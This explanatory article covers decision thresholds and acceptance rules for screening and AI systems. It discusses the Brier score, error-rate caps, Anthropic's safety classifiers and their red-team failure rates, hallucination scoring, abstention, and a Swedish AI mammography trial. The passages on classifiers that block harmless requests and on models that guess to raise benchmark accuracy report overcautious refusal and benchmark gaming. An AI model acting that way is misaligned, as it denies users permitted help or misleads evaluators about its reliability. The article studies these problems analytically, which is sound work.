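When k is uncertain, a developer can average the cost over the values people consider plausible. The Brier score averages the cost over every possible k. It is the average squared difference between the system's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative.

If a false positive costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, the best threshold is c. A negative with score s is a false positive at every threshold below s, and adding up the costs over those thresholds gives s²/2. A positive with score s is a miss at every threshold above s, which gives (1 − s)²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

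Half of those thresholds are above 50%, where a false positive is worse than a miss, so most of the range is irrelevant to cancer screening. *A Consequentialist Critique* therefore restricts the average to a plausible range, which for tamoxifen is 1.66% to 3%. The method treats any lower score as 1.66% and any higher one as 3%, which doesn't change the decision at any threshold inside the range. It then subtracts the result a perfect model would get after the same adjustment.

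The paper compares four models that predict breast cancer. One of them, which the researchers had adjusted for a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others. Over the plausible range of thresholds, it had the best score, about 18% lower than theirs. The choice of range can therefore move a model from worst to best, although none of these models was good at ranking women by risk, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61.

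*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, which shares its lead author, Gerardo Flores, keeps k fixed and averages over prevalence instead. It spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so that a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is centred near 1 in 1,000. Averaging over k and prevalence together leads to formulas that the paper considers too opaque for practical use. But a service with only two systems to compare can simply calculate a few combinations. These are the weighted costs per 100,000 people, with both thresholds fixed:

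| Prevalence | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | A 2,990; B 10,200 | A 3,990; B 10,450 | A 5,990; B 10,950 |
| 1% | A 3,980; B 10,400 | A 5,980; B 10,900 | A 9,980; B 11,900 |
| 2% | A 5,960; B 10,800 | A 9,960; B 11,800 | A 17,960; B 13,800 |

The average cost is about 7,400 false positives for A and 11,200 for B. B is better only in the bottom right corner, so the service should buy A unless it thinks that corner is the most likely. The unit affects the average, because costs measured in false positives grow with k, which gives the highest ratios the most influence. Here, A also has the lower average if the service measures costs in misses.

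### Capping one error rate

Another common rule, which does not use k, is to set a limit on one error rate and then make the other as low as possible. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026) traces this approach to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who showed that in many cases there is a best decision rule for any given limit. If the health service caps the false positive rate at 5%, it can buy A but not B. If the cap is 10%, it can buy either and should choose B, which misses fewer cancers.

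A cap on the false positive rate sets a firm limit, which a cost ratio can't do. It is also easy to explain and requires less information than the cost-minimising rule. The scores don't have to be calibrated, nobody has to know the prevalence, and the developer can set the threshold using only negative examples, which are usually plentiful.

However, a cap can imply an unreasonable k. Under the 10% cap, choosing B over A means accepting about 53 extra false positives for each extra cancer found. If the cancer were ten times rarer, the same cap would still lead to choosing B, but with about 530 extra false positives for each extra cancer found.

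A cap on one error rate also does not limit the other. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) shows this with data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Rava and Gang randomly divided the data 1,000 times and capped one error rate at 25%. The capped rate was usually below the limit, but the other was well above 25%. If the scores of positives and negatives overlap too much, no threshold can keep both rates low, so Rava and Gang let the system abstain from deciding some cases.

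They also warn that a threshold that meets a cap on a sample may exceed it in the population. If a developer chooses the threshold that flags exactly 50 of 1,000 negatives, the true false positive rate is above 5% about half the time. To be 95% sure of staying under 5%, the developer needs a threshold that flags no more than 38.

### Anthropic's safety classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets the thresholds of its safety classifiers by capping error rates. These classifiers are separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block exchanges that could help someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. Here, a positive is a harmful exchange, a miss is a harmful exchange that gets through, and a false positive is a harmless exchange that the classifiers block. Caps suit this task because harmless conversations are abundant, while real attempts to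 get dangerous help are rare and their frequency is unknown.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. An early prototype put safety first and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For the improved version, the researchers tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most harmful attempts within three limits:

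| Harmless test questions | Limit |
|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations with several turns | False positive rate at most 0.5 points higher than without the classifiers |
| Real chatbot questions with a single turn | False positive rate at most 5% |
| Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones | False positive rate at most 5 points higher than without the classifiers |

The resulting system blocked over 95% of a large set of automated attempts to get information about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this rise was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to measure the extra refusals precisely.

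Whether the classifiers are worth a 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate depends on how rare real attempts are. Suppose that 10 in every million conversations are real attempts, an invented figure. The classifiers would then stop about 8 more of them than the model alone, but would also cause 3,800 extra refusals. That is worthwhile if a miss is at least about 470 times as bad as a needless refusal, which is easy to believe if a miss could help someone build a chemical weapon.

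*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) presents a two-stage system. A check that takes very little computation screens all traffic using Claude's internal activity and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of that traffic, so it cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that reached the second stage. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computation, whereas the 2025 system added 23.7%.

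The second check makes a false positive at the first stage less harmful, because it leads to another check, which the user usually doesn't notice, instead of a refusal. This raises k for the first stage, so its threshold should be lower.

Suppose the health service in the screening example uses B as a first stage, and a specialist then reviews the 10,850 people it flags. The specialist clears 90% of the false positives but also mistakenly clears 2% of the flagged people who have cancer. That leaves 990 false positives and 69 misses, with a weighted cost of 2,370 at k = 20. If each review costs a twentieth of a full follow-up examination, the total is about 2,900, less than half of A's 5,980. The total stays below A's as long as a review costs less than a third of an examination. However, the specialist never sees the 50 people with cancer whom B clears, so the first stage needs a threshold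 low enough that it clears very few people with cancer.

Anthropic's figures of 0.38% and 0.05% for needless refusals aren't comparable, so they don't show how much the new system reduced them. The 0.38% is an increase over the model's own refusals, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of traffic flagged by the new two-stage system, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to this wider range, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. Cunningham and colleagues also ran a version of the older design with new thresholds, and its refusal rate was 0.073%. The two-stage system's rate is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more compute.

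Anthropic later found another way to make false positives do less harm. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, flag a request, an older model answers it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's view that this is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". This makes a lower threshold easier to justify. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, although on average they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A lower threshold is also easier to justify when a miss could do more harm. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses.

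Even when the average is under 5%, the rate can be much higher for some users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A working biologist or chemist may therefore encounter far more false positives than the average user, and a cap on the overall rate doesn't prevent that.

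Misses also need to be counted differently when someone is trying to cause them, because a determined adversary, unlike a tumour, can change tactics and try again after being detected. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the rate in the 2025 automated tests, someone who made 16 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure and can reuse whatever works. The share of attempts that a system blocks is therefore a poor measure of how long it would withstand an adversary.

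Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for weaknesses and counted the serious failures they found per thousand attempts. They classed a failure as serious if a single method produced detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Final two-stage system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

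The final system has the lower rate, but one failure is very little evidence. The 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from almost zero to 0.028, which is above the older design's 0.019. The number of failures found also depends on the testers. Testers who submit many hopeless attempts lower the rate without making the system any safer, so it helps to report the effort as well. The one serious failure took 30 hours to find, in a programme of about 1,700 hours. For an earlier two-stage version, experts outside the paid programme found more serious weaknesses than the programme's own testers did.

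## Scoring systems that may decline to answer

The systems discussed so far must either flag or clear each case. Many systems can also abstain, by declining to answer or by passing the case to someone else. A chatbot can reply "I don't know", and a screening program can leave a difficult scan to a specialist. But accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

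### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever there is any chance of being right. Under this rule, someone who doesn't know a stranger's birthday should still name a date, because the guess will be right about once in 365 times.

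Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, because common scoring methods reward guessing over declining to answer. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks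 reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI judge gives marks out of ten. The suggested mark is 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

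The revised version of the paper, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. (Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI.)

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The researchers then told both models to always guess, because only right answers would earn credit. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

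If GPT-5-mini's earlier answers stayed the same, about 9% of its answers to the questions it had previously declined were right, compared with 43% of its earlier answers. It had been declining the questions it was likely to get wrong, and this had lowered its accuracy.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile when

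p − (1 − p) × L > 0

p > L / (1 + L)

A tester who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some target t can therefore set the penalty at

L = t / (1 − t)

because L / (1 + L) then equals t.

| Confidence target (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%.

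The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two invented models, M and N, take a test of 1,000 questions. M answers all of them, while N abstains on 400:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% | 200 | −600 | −3,000 |
| Model N | 550 | 50 | 400 | 55% | 500 | 400 | 100 |

M scores higher than N only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1/7. If M differs from N only by guessing where N abstains, 50 of its 400 guesses were right, or 12.5%, and guesses with that success rate break even at a penalty of 1/7. If the penalty is above 11, N's score is below zero, and it would score higher by answering nothing.

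Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the penalty in the question itself, with an instruction such as "Answer only if you are > t confident". They also propose doing this in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because specialised hallucination tests get little attention. Stating the penalty allows a single model to do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas a hidden penalty favours bold models when it is low and cautious models when it is high.

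### Testing the proposal on four models

The Nature version adds an experiment on whether different scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, and each then judged whether its own two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

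These are the results when the question didn't mention a penalty, without the safeguard and then with it. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores:

| | Right | Wrong | Score per question, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

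The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. But it removed two to four wrong answers for each right answer it lost, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the safeguard for that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The table also shows that a penalty of 1 favours the safeguard even when the question doesn't state the penalty. The experiment therefore supports penalising wrong answers more strongly than it supports announcing the penalty.

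Announcing the penalty helped the models when they worked without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

The AA-Omniscience benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, launch announcement, 2025). Its main measure is an index from −100 to 100, calculated as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

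When the index launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and the company now calls the index the net score.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

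hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Right answers don't appear in this formula. The rate is therefore not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The difference can be large:

| | Right (accuracy) | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
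|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M (invented) | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 100% | 20 |
| Model N (invented) | 55% | 5% | 40% | 8% | 11% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 11% | 54 |

The two real models were tested in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis reports both models' net scores, Fable 5.1's accuracy and Carbon's hallucination rate. The other figures are calculated from these, with some rounding. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, and Carbon had the highest net score.

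About three-quarters of Fable 5.1's answers were right, but someone who saw only its hallucination rate of 69% might think that most of what it says is false. A low rate can mislead too. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so its accuracy must have been below 50%.

The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose model N learned the answers to 300 of the 400 questions it had declined. It would now have 850 right answers and still have 50 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to 33% because the denominator would shrink from 450 questions to 150. Comparisons of hallucination rates should therefore include accuracy.

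The net score has a different limitation, a fixed penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Fable 5.1 would overtake Carbon if the penalty were less than about half a point. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 18 per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about −130.

Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the total to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists the same weights for version 5.0. Of these 15 points, Carbon earns about 10.3, Fable 5.1 earns about 8.4, and a model that declined every question would earn 5.

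Because the index combines accuracy with hallucination rate, it gives Fable 5.1 almost no credit for replacing an abstention with a right answer. The model's accuracy would rise, but so would its hallucination rate, because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by a smaller total, and the two changes would roughly cancel out. The net score avoids this problem because every extra right answer adds the same amount.

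### Passing cases to a person

Classifiers could abstain long before chatbots existed. As Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a rule that C. K. Chow described in 1970 is to answer only when the probability of being right is above a threshold set by the costs. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct decision costs nothing and rejecting a case, meaning declining to decide it, costs r. Deciding then costs 1 − p on average, so the system should reject the case when

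1 − p > r

If the penalty for declining to answer is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

When a system declines a medical case, the case goes to a person, who takes time over it and may also get it wrong. The rejection cost r should include both the time and the possible errors, and the cost of the errors depends on the case.

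In the screening example with k = 20, clearing someone whose probability of cancer is p costs 20p on average, and flagging them costs 1 − p. Suppose the service can also ask the specialist from the earlier two-stage example, who wrongly flags 10% of the people without the cancer and misses 2% of those with it. If each review costs a twentieth of a follow-up examination, the average cost of asking is

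0.05 + 0.10 × (1 − p) + 20 × 0.02 × p = 0.15 + 0.3p

This is less than the cost of clearing the person when p is above 0.8%, and less than the cost of flagging them when p is below 65%. The specialist should therefore see everyone between those two values. The range shrinks as reviews become more expensive:

| Cost of one review, in examinations | Clear | Pass to the specialist | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
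| 0.05 | Below 0.8% | 0.8% to 65% | Above 65% |
| 0.50 | Below 3.0% | 3.0% to 31% | Above 31% |
| 0.85 or more | Below 4.8% | Nobody | Above 4.8% |

The specialist's errors matter as much as the cost of a review. If the specialist missed 20% of cancers instead of 2%, and a review still cost 0.05, the service should flag everyone above 17% without asking the specialist. The service has to measure the specialist's errors on the cases the system passes on. Those cases are likely to be harder than average, so a specialist who misses 2% of all cancers may miss a much larger share of the cancers among them.

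Researchers usually describe a system that abstains with two numbers, which Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) define in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Model N has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 8.3%. Both numbers are needed because a system can usually lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest questions.

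### Arbitrary penalties and needless abstention

Kalai and colleagues argue that a tester using confidence targets can choose the penalty for a wrong answer arbitrarily, or even at random, provided the question states it, because the test then measures whether the model can adjust to it. This is their reply to the objection that nobody knows the right penalty. They agree that the harm depends on the situation, since a wrong capacity limit for a lift is much worse than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

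That argument is a good defence of a benchmark, but it doesn't establish how safe a model is in use. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a confidence threshold. A high score at a stated confidence threshold of 90% doesn't show what the model will do when a nurse asks about a dose and mentions no penalty. Testers should also run the questions without a stated penalty and publish the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that a hospital can apply its own penalty for wrong answers.

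Another objection is that abstaining can do harm, although these scoring rules count it as zero. A voter whose question in Spanish gets no answer, as often happened in the midterm chatbot test, still needs to know where and when to vote. If an abstention costs a points, answering is worthwhile when

p > (L − a) / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention scores 0, the model should normally answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If an abstention loses 1 point instead, the threshold falls to 50%. If an abstention loses as many points as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

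Tests also need to show whether a model abstains on the right questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. They measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining just before it produced its first word. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though the models' internal activity contained information that could help identify them.

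A small program trained on part of that activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often and made 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. At least some needless abstentions are therefore avoidable, but a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions would not detect them.

### Whether models adjust to a stated penalty

The proposal depends on models responding to the stated penalty. In the Nature experiment, the four models abstained more as the confidence target rose in all cases but one. Moon's experiments, published in November 2026, are much less encouraging, although they used smaller models.

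Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated target of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of 500 factual questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

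Abstention was already at 93% with the line and a target of 50%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also found that four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the target increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points. A tester who saw only the jump to 91% could easily conclude that the models were weighing the risk of a wrong answer, when they were mainly reacting to the wording.

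Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a target of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the target changes the model's confidence. Yet without the added line, an average of 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal across five targets, and for one version the figure was 40%.

Poor confidence estimates don't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. Their choices still barely changed with the target.

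Models can also decline too often. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of just 10%.

A model can in principle be trained to follow targets, but the result can be fragile, as Moon's attempt with OLMo 3 7B shows. After training with targets of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at a target of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to over 90%. Training with four targets fixed the first problem but not the second.

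The alternative is to apply the target outside the model. The system queries the model about whether its answer is correct, converts the response into a calibrated probability, and withholds the answer if the probability is below the target. With this method, Moon's models answered 46% of questions at a target of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, all 12 versions scored higher than with the "I abstain" line. At 75%, there was no clear difference on average.

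Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026 using Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger open model. They trained a separate "selector" to decide which answers to release, using 8,000 of the model's answers marked right or wrong. Across targets of 65% and 85% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler calibrated filter released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Greater caution alone could not explain the selector's lower error rate, because it would have reduced the number of answers released. Retraining the model brought no consistent improvement.

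Both methods could score below a policy of never answering when the questions changed. Terven and colleagues' selector did so when they moved it from TriviaQA to another set of questions, NQ-Open. Moon's external threshold did so at a target of 75% when it was calibrated on TriviaQA and then used on PopQA.

These experiments don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would behave, since the largest model in either study had 32 billion parameters. But a developer can easily check by asking the same questions at several targets and seeing whether abstention rises. If it doesn't, the developer should apply the target outside the model and calibrate it on questions like those users will ask.

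## Setting the acceptable level of error

The acceptance level is the performance a system must reach before anyone may use it. A developer can move the decision threshold to help the system reach that level, but the level itself should not change.

Suppose the health service in the screening example already has doctors who read every scan, with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Among the 100,000 people, they miss 150 cancers and flag 2,970 people who don't have the disease. Here are four acceptance levels the service might set, all with invented limits:

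| Acceptance level | System A | System B | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 90% and specificity of at least 95% | Fails (80%, 98%) | Fails (95%, 90%) | Fail (85%, 97%) |
| Weighted cost of at most 6,000 at k = 20 | Passes (5,980) | Fails (10,900) | Pass (5,970) |
| Weighted cost no higher than the doctors' at k = 20 | Fails (5,980) | Fails (10,900) | Set the level (5,970) |
| At most 100 missed cancers | Fails (200) | Passes (50) | Fail (150) |

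None of these limits looks unreasonable, but both systems fail the first and third, only A meets the second, and only B meets the fourth.

### Floors, cost limits and limits on harm

Separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity are the easiest rule to check, and they don't require a value for k. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of an AI system that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its work. In 900 people with diabetes, it had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, which met the targets for the US Food and Drug Administration. Targets should be set before the results are known, as these were, because a seller who already knew system A's results could propose minimums of 80% and 95%, which A would pass.

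The weakness of floors is that they reject a system that falls just short on one measure, however well it does on the other. A system with 89.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity fails the first rule in the table, while one with exactly 90% and 95% passes. At k = 20, the first has a weighted cost of 2,119 and the second 6,950. Even system A, at 5,980, has a lower weighted cost than the system that just passes. These floors make most sense if k is between about 30 and 99, where a system that just meets them has a lower weighted cost than either A or B.

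The doctors do not meet the minimum standards either. If the service rejects both systems for failing to meet them, patients stay with doctors who miss 15% of cancers, so the service also needs a plan for when neither the systems nor the doctors meet the standards.

A limit on weighted cost has no such edges, because a good result on one error can make up for a poor result on the other. But a system with no false positives and 300 misses would have a weighted cost of 6,000 at k = 20 and would pass, although it missed 30% of the cancers. A service that finds this intolerable can also set a minimum sensitivity. The service should also state the prevalence the limit assumes, because A would fail if the cancer became twice as common, even though the system hadn't changed.

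An absolute limit on harm suits people who think that some harms should never be traded against benefits. How strict the limit is depends on how many people the system serves. If 1% of the people screened have cancer, a limit of 100 missed cancers requires a sensitivity of at least 90% when the system screens 100,000 people, and at least 99% when it screens a million. This makes sense if the aim is to limit the total harm from one product. But it also means that a national service could miss only a tenth as many cancers as ten regional services that together do the same work.

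The limit can also apply to one person's risk over repeated screenings. If each round is independent, someone without the cancer has an 18% chance of at least one false positive over ten rounds with system A and a 65% chance with system B. The rounds may not be independent, because the same harmless spot may cause a false positive every time. Fewer people would then have false positives, but some would have many.

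Setting a limit on deaths or injuries also requires an estimate of how often errors cause harm. If one in ten missed cancers leads to a death that earlier treatment would have prevented, a limit of ten deaths allows 100 misses. If one in five does, the limit allows only 50, which B just meets. Any limit on misses also needs a limit on false positives, because a system could avoid all misses by flagging everyone.

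### Comparing with current practice

The comparison with doctors avoids the hardest part of the other rules, which is finding a number to defend. If the service insists that a new system be no worse on either error, it must reject A, which misses more cancers than the doctors, and B, which flags more healthy people. If it allows one error to offset the other, the answer depends on k:

| | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
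|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3,980 | 5,980 | 11,980 | 21,980 |
| Doctors | 4,470 | 5,970 | 10,470 | 17,970 |
| System B | 10,400 | 10,900 | 12,400 | 14,900 |

A has the lowest weighted cost when k is below 19.8, the doctors when k is between 19.8 and 69.3, and B when k is above 69.3. At k = 20, the doctors' weighted cost is 10 units lower than A's, which is equivalent to half a missed cancer. These figures ignore the doctors' time. If reading one scan costs even a hundredth as much as a follow-up examination, reading 100,000 scans adds 1,000 units to the doctors' cost, and A is clearly better at k = 20.

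The result also depends on what the system replaces. In a region with no screening, current practice is to flag nobody, and A improves on that whenever k is above 2.5. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to spot a suspicious mole. An AI system that replaced the dermatologists would have to outperform them, but one that only supplemented the general practitioners' checks could be acceptable at a lower level of performance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also ask whether the standard should be the average doctor or the best one. Some critics would set the standard higher than either, because patients may find it harder to contest an AI system's decision.

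If doctors will use the system rather than be replaced by it, the fair comparison is between doctors with and without it. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that compared 92% with 74% would expect a large improvement, but giving its physicians access to the model might change very little.

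### Whether the estimate or its bound must pass

An acceptance rule has to state whether only the measured value must meet the required level, or whether the worse end of its confidence interval must meet it too. If system B finds 95 of 100 cancers in a test, its measured sensitivity of 95% meets a 90% minimum, but the lower end of the interval is about 89%, which does not. If it finds 190 of 200, its measured sensitivity is still 95%, but the lower end is about 91%, which meets the minimum.

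For safety, it is better to compare the floor with the bound than with the measured value. Suppose a system actually finds 88% of cancers, the floor is 90%, and the test includes 100 positives. If the measured value has to reach the floor, the system has a one-in-three chance of passing, and a developer who can take the test three times has a 70% chance of passing at least once. If the bound has to reach the floor, the chance of passing a single test is about 1 in 200.

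The drawback is that some good systems also fail. B does find 95% of cancers, but with only 100 positives in the test, its lower bound would exceed the required minimum less than half the time. Its developer can fix that by running a larger test, so the company that wants to sell the system pays to resolve the doubt, not the patients.

A test that finds no significant difference between a new system and current practice does not show that they are equally good, although people often read it that way. Almost any two systems will show no significant difference if the test is small enough. A non-inferiority trial addresses this by fixing in advance the largest deterioration that the researchers would accept, called the margin. The new system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

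### The Swedish mammography trial

Swedish researchers applied this rule in the first randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and later excluded 19. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

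| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The numbers of interval cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The false positives and precision are calculated from the numbers of women called back, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, an earlier analysis of the same trial by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025). ecancer gives false positive rates of 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, but the rates were 1.46% and 1.45%, so nearly all of that gap comes from rounding.

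Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. The trial counts them as misses, although ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of them on the earlier mammogram. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed. But the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers, because the true rate could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The pass was also narrow, since by the standard formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have put the upper end just above 1.20.

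The 20% relative margin allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, in exchange for 44% fewer readings by radiologists. People can reasonably disagree about that exchange, but the researchers stated it openly and in advance.

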